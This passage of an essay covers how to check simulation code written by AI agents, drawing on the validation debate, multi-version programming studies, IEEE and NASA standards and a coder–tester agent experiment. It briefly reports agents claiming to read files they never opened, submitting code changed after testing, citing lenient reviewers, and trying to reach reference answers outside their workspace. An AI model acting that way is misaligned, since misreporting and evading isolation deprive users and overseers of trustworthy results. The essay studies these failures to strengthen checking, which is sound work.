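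The system chose these numbers by comparing the friction with a reference at 99 points, and the 7.89% comes from the same 99 points, so it measures how well the tuning went and isn't a validation. The reference was a direct numerical simulation, a very detailed calculation that needs no turbulence model, rather than an experiment. Somasekharan and colleagues say they haven't tested the correction on other shapes or flow speeds, and in an appendix they call it a "candidate model". The correction uses a patch centred 8.69 hill heights along this hill, a position with no obvious counterpart on an aircraft wing.

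The search also targeted only the friction error, so a user can't tell from a lower error whether the model predicts more accurately where the flow reattaches. In the original turbulence model, the flow reattached 7.75 hill heights downstream, compared with 4.73 in the reference.

### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that it's impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that the model is true. They were writing about models that governments use for public decisions, such as those that predict whether buried nuclear waste will stay in place.

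They argue that a mathematician can prove a statement because the definitions contain everything relevant to it, whereas a groundwater model also depends on facts that nobody fully knows, such as how easily water passes through the rock between boreholes. Geologists measure this on a small scale and then have to estimate it for blocks that may be kilometres across.

A successful prediction can't remove this uncertainty, because different models can make the same prediction. Two mistakes can also cancel, as when the code without drag printed the right landing speed because it also used the wrong drop height. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is therefore a logical error. A match provides at most what Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation, which is always partial and grows stronger with more tests and more varied ones.

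In a 1998 reply, Roache accused Oreskes and colleagues of having "no intuitive concept of error tolerance", of range of applicability or of common sense. An engineer choosing a heat exchanger needs to know that the predicted heat transfer is within, say, 10% of the real value under the conditions the exchanger will meet, not that the theory of air behind the prediction is true. Measurements can support a claim of that accuracy.

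The Yucca Mountain engineers proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in this case complying with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also ask who decides what accuracy is acceptable, since modellers who can't meet a strict criterion may replace it with a looser one. The heat exchanger with the 10 W uncertainty shows that this risk is real, but that risk is a better reason to set the tolerance before the comparison than to give up on bounded claims.

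The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both believe that agreement with data is a matter of degree and that no program can be validated once and for all. Oreskes and colleagues are right that the word "validated" encourages people to claim more than a degree of agreement. They prefer to describe a model's performance with words such as "good" or "poor", which lead readers to ask what standard was used.

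The dispute matters most when a model's intended use can't be tested. An engineer can measure a heat exchanger across its whole operating range, so Roache's reply works well there, but nobody can test a waste store over the thousands of years it has to work. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater forecasts with later outcomes and found that none of the models had predicted accurately. Some had matched past data well but failed because they misrepresented the system or because conditions changed in ways the modellers hadn't expected.

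## How independent must the checker be, and what should the report say?

An agent can run most of these checks on its own code, such as deriving a manufactured solution, refining the grid or comparing a result with published measurements. But the check may then contain the same error as the code, so it is more useful when the checker shares fewer of the code's author's mistakes.

Suppose the checker would make the same mistake as the author in a quarter of all wrong simulations. Those simulations pass, so a correct simulation is at most four times as likely to pass as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25 = 4), even if the checker catches every other mistake. A simulation with a 50% chance of being right would have at most an 80% chance after passing. If the checker shares only 5% of the mistakes, the maximum ratio is 20, and the chance can rise to 95%.

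### From a fresh session to a measurement

Different checkers share different mistakes with the author.

| Checker | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes that tend to remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session of the same model | Assumptions carried over from the first session | The model's usual misreadings and gaps in knowledge |
| Model from another family | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that many models make |
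| Tester that can't see the code | Wrong results that the code or its comments make look reasonable | Misreadings that coder and tester share, and faults with no effect on the tested outputs |
| Separate implementation | Programming slips and faults in one numerical method | Wrong equations that both programs use |
| Outside expert | Misread requests and missing physics | Assumptions common in the field, and oversights |
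| Measurement | Wrong assumptions about the real system | Measurement errors, and anything outside the tested conditions |

Checking the code in a fresh session helps less than one might hope. In Kaddour and colleagues' work, fresh sessions of the model that had written the code were badly overconfident when reviewing it. Using a checker from another model family removes any self-preference, but the models also overrated each other's patches. In Schwartz's physics project, models from three families missed some of the same terms.

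Whether a checker sees the code can matter as much as which model does the checking. A reviewer who reads the drag-free code for the falling ball may find a comment that drag is negligible and accept it. A tester with only the request must work out a landing speed with drag, and will notice that 44.3 m/s is too fast. But a tester who can't read the code would probably have missed the factor of 0.27 in Nguyen's project, because the outputs matched the reference. It may therefore be worth using one checker with access to the code and one without.

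A separate program for the ball would expose an arithmetic error but not a drag law that both programs get wrong. An expert might notice the wrong law, though experts also make mistakes, such as the wrong signs in the MooseBench reference files. A radar reading doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of drag, but it can't show which line of the code is wrong.

### An experiment with a coder and a tester

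*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* used its 17 finite element tasks to try out a tester that can't see the code. A coder agent wrote the program. A tester agent received the same specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read. The tester wrote its own tests, reran them on each new version, and sent the coder written comments with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester could approve a submission.

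The table compares the two pairings of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with each model working alone. The last column gives the estimated probability that three attempts at the same task would all succeed.

| Arrangement | Successful attempts | All three of three attempts succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra alone, in one pass | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, in one pass | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 84.7% |
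| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9% | 88.8% |

Both pairs did better than either model alone, but not all of the gain can be credited to the tester. The coders in the pairs could also run and revise their code, which the models working alone could not do. Without a tester, running code in the simpler of the study's two agent set-ups raised the last measure by 11 to 12 points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra gained 20 points with a tester. The pairs also used more computing, and Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison with single agents on equal budgets.

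One case, a calculation of how a rubber-like solid deforms, gives more direct evidence that the tester helped. Fable's first version matched an exact answer for uniform stretching to about eleven decimal places. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the whole boundary uniformly. The interior should have moved with it, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative and fixed it. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the hidden evaluation.

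All 170 attempts ended with the tester's approval, but 16 of the approved programs were wrong, six by Astra and ten by Fable. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks that required the model to write the formulas for the same triangular plate element. When another version of the plate task supplied these formulas, both pairs succeeded every time. Across all 15 models working in one pass, only four of 75 attempts to write the formulas had succeeded.

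This suggests that the coder and tester shared a gap that a second model could not fill. Skill at writing tests didn't help either. In the separate test-writing experiment, 65% of Astra's tests for the harder plate task had succeeded, yet as a tester it approved all five of Fable's wrong solutions to that task.

### Separate authors make the same mistakes

People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method that engineers were using in aircraft and railways. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The method's predicted reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

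Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results 99% of the time. Most of the programs were more reliable than the students had estimated.

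But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the tests. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

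The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their result is more damaging to another idea from the time, that engineers could run two programs on many inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the programs agreed. A user who asks two agents for the same simulation and trusts the result because their outputs match makes the same assumption.

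Disagreement is more informative than agreement. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine commercial packages that process seismic data for oil exploration. All nine applied the same 14 published algorithms to the same data, with settings fixed by a 46-page document. Their results agreed to six significant figures at the start but only one by the end, which Hatton says could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. Results from a single package run on different computers still agreed to four figures, so the hardware was not the main cause. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software* (Hatton and Roberts) reports that the disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

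The researchers reported several of the discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault in every case and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. This is strong evidence that comparing separate programs exposes mistakes. It doesn't show how often all nine packages made the same mistake, because that would not have produced a discrepancy.

Safety engineers already treat disagreement between programs as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which signals turned red if two programs gave different results. An agent should likewise report when its simulation disagrees with a second program, instead of choosing the result it prefers.

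### What engineering standards ask for

Customers who pay for critical software don't rely only on the developer's word. IEEE (2005), in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, describes three kinds of independence:

- *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in writing the software and form their own understanding of the problem.
- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation chooses what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval.
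- *Financial independence* means that the developer doesn't control the budget for checking.

The tester in the finite element experiment had some managerial as well as technical independence, because it chose the tests and controlled the approval. Without managerial independence, the agent being checked can cite whichever reviewer is most lenient, as agents did in Kirgis and colleagues' study. A fresh session that the coding agent starts, instructs and summarises has little independence of any kind. It most resembles what IEEE calls internal checking, where the developer's colleagues may overlook an error because they share the developer's assumptions.

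IEEE lets separate teams share established tools and doesn't require fresh testing of tools with a long history of use. For those tools, the priority is to verify the input data. This suits simulations in established programs such as MOOSE or OpenFOAM. IEEE's recommendation to compare software with an independently built prototype is less convincing. IEEE acknowledges that both could contain similar errors but considers this unlikely, whereas Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed together ten times as often as expected by chance.

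The strictest form, with all three kinds of independence, is for software whose failure could kill people or end a mission. The current edition, IEEE (2025), also sets different requirements for different integrity levels.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grades a model from 0 to 4 on five factors: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of its development. It separately assesses each set of results, including the inputs and their uncertainty. NASA originally developed the standard partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident.

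A grade of 0 means "insufficient evidence", and there is no partial credit. For validation, a 2 requires agreement with measurements from a similar system, and a 4 requires agreement with the real system in its real environment over its full range of operation. For technical review, an internal review can earn at most a 2, and a 4 requires outside reviewers and an independent evaluation of the other factors. NASA defines peer review as the work of "persons" of equal technical standing, so it isn't clear that an agent's review of its own code would earn any grade.

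NASA advises against combining the grades. A simulation graded 4 for verification and 0 for validation would average 2, the same as one graded 2 for both, although nobody has compared the first with a real system. A score of 9.5/10 is even less informative, because the reader never sees the separate grades.

### A table of claims instead of a score

NASA's grades describe a whole model, but a user usually has to act on one or two specific statements. An agent can replace its score with a table that lists each statement, which of the three questions it answers, and the evidence that supports it. The evidence should be something the reader can open, such as a log or a data file, because some agents have reported reading files they never opened.

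The table should also name whoever produced the evidence, so the reader can judge which mistakes they may share with the author. It should identify the version of the code they tested. In 15 cases, Hamdi and colleagues' agents submitted code they had changed after testing it. Fourteen of these came from the set-up that required the latest run to end without an error but didn't require that run to test the submitted code.

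The last column gives the result that would have refuted the claim, ideally written down before the check. For the heat engine, suppose the user asked for the efficiency, and the agent delivered version 3 of its code with "9.5/10, physics validated". After some checking by the user and a separate agent, the table might look like this:

| Claim | Question | Evidence | Produced by | Code version | What would refute it |
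| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At an assumed efficiency of 0.40, 1,000 W of heat gives 400 W of work and 600 W of waste heat | Does the code solve its equations? | Hand calculation agrees | User | 3 | Any other output |
| The code works out the engine's efficiency | Is this what the user requested? | **Refuted:** with the input set to 0.10, the code printed 0.10 | Separate agent | 3 | A printed efficiency that always equals the input |
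| An efficiency of 0.40 is possible between 600 K and 300 K | Does it describe the world? (only in part) | The Carnot limit is 0.50 | Original agent, repeated by user | None needed | A limit below 0.40 |
| The real engine has an efficiency of 0.40 | Does it describe the world? | None | Nobody | None | Measurements that exclude 0.40 |

The table omits the energy balance because that check would have passed at any efficiency, so its last column would be empty. It omits the 9.5 for the same reason.

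The user wanted to know the engine's efficiency, and the table shows that nobody has determined it. The table also suggests testing the engine next. If a test at exactly 1,000 W of heat gave 330 W of work, with a standard uncertainty of 20 W, the efficiency would be between about 0.29 and 0.37, and the claim of 0.40 would fail.

An agent can also put false entries in a table or pad it with trivial claims that all pass. The user should therefore choose the most important claims, starting with the one the decision depends on, and look at the evidence for them.

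### What checking costs and when a self-check is enough

Checks by other models are now cheap. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was once a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that people have begun trying it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. In the finite element study, the 85 attempts with Astra as coder and Fable as tester cost $65.72, about 77 cents each, compared with about 45 cents per attempt for a single agent built on Claude Opus 5.

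The pair delivered wrong code in 7.1% of attempts, versus 12.9% for Fable alone in one pass. If using the pair caused the whole difference, 100 attempts would cost about $77 and prevent about six errors. The pair is then worth using if an error costs more than about $13.

Expert review is worth paying for only when more is at stake. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 and would catch every remaining error. If the chance of an error is 7.1%, the review pays for itself when an undetected error would cost more than about $14,000. The fee would be too high for a classroom demonstration but trivial next to the price of a $20 million well. The break-even point is much lower if the code is more likely to be wrong, as it was for most models on the MOOSE requests.

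Adding more models is a poor substitute for a different kind of evidence. A third model with the same knowledge gap would probably not have helped with the triangular plate element, but a textbook with the correct formulas would have. The National Academies recommend checking more of the software, regardless of the expense, when an undiscovered error would have severe consequences. They also warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to check less.

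A self-check is often enough when a mistake would do little harm and be noticed quickly, for example when an agent runs rough simulations to decide which of ten designs to simulate carefully. It can also be enough when the agent runs the check but someone else supplied the answer. If a program for the heated rod has to match a textbook solution at the expected order of accuracy, it matters little who starts the run, provided that the agent can't change the test and the user can see the log.

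The user also has to prevent the agent from accessing some of the answers. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, and the researchers had to isolate them. An agent that finds the reference can copy it, and a match is then not evidence that the agent could solve a problem that has no reference.
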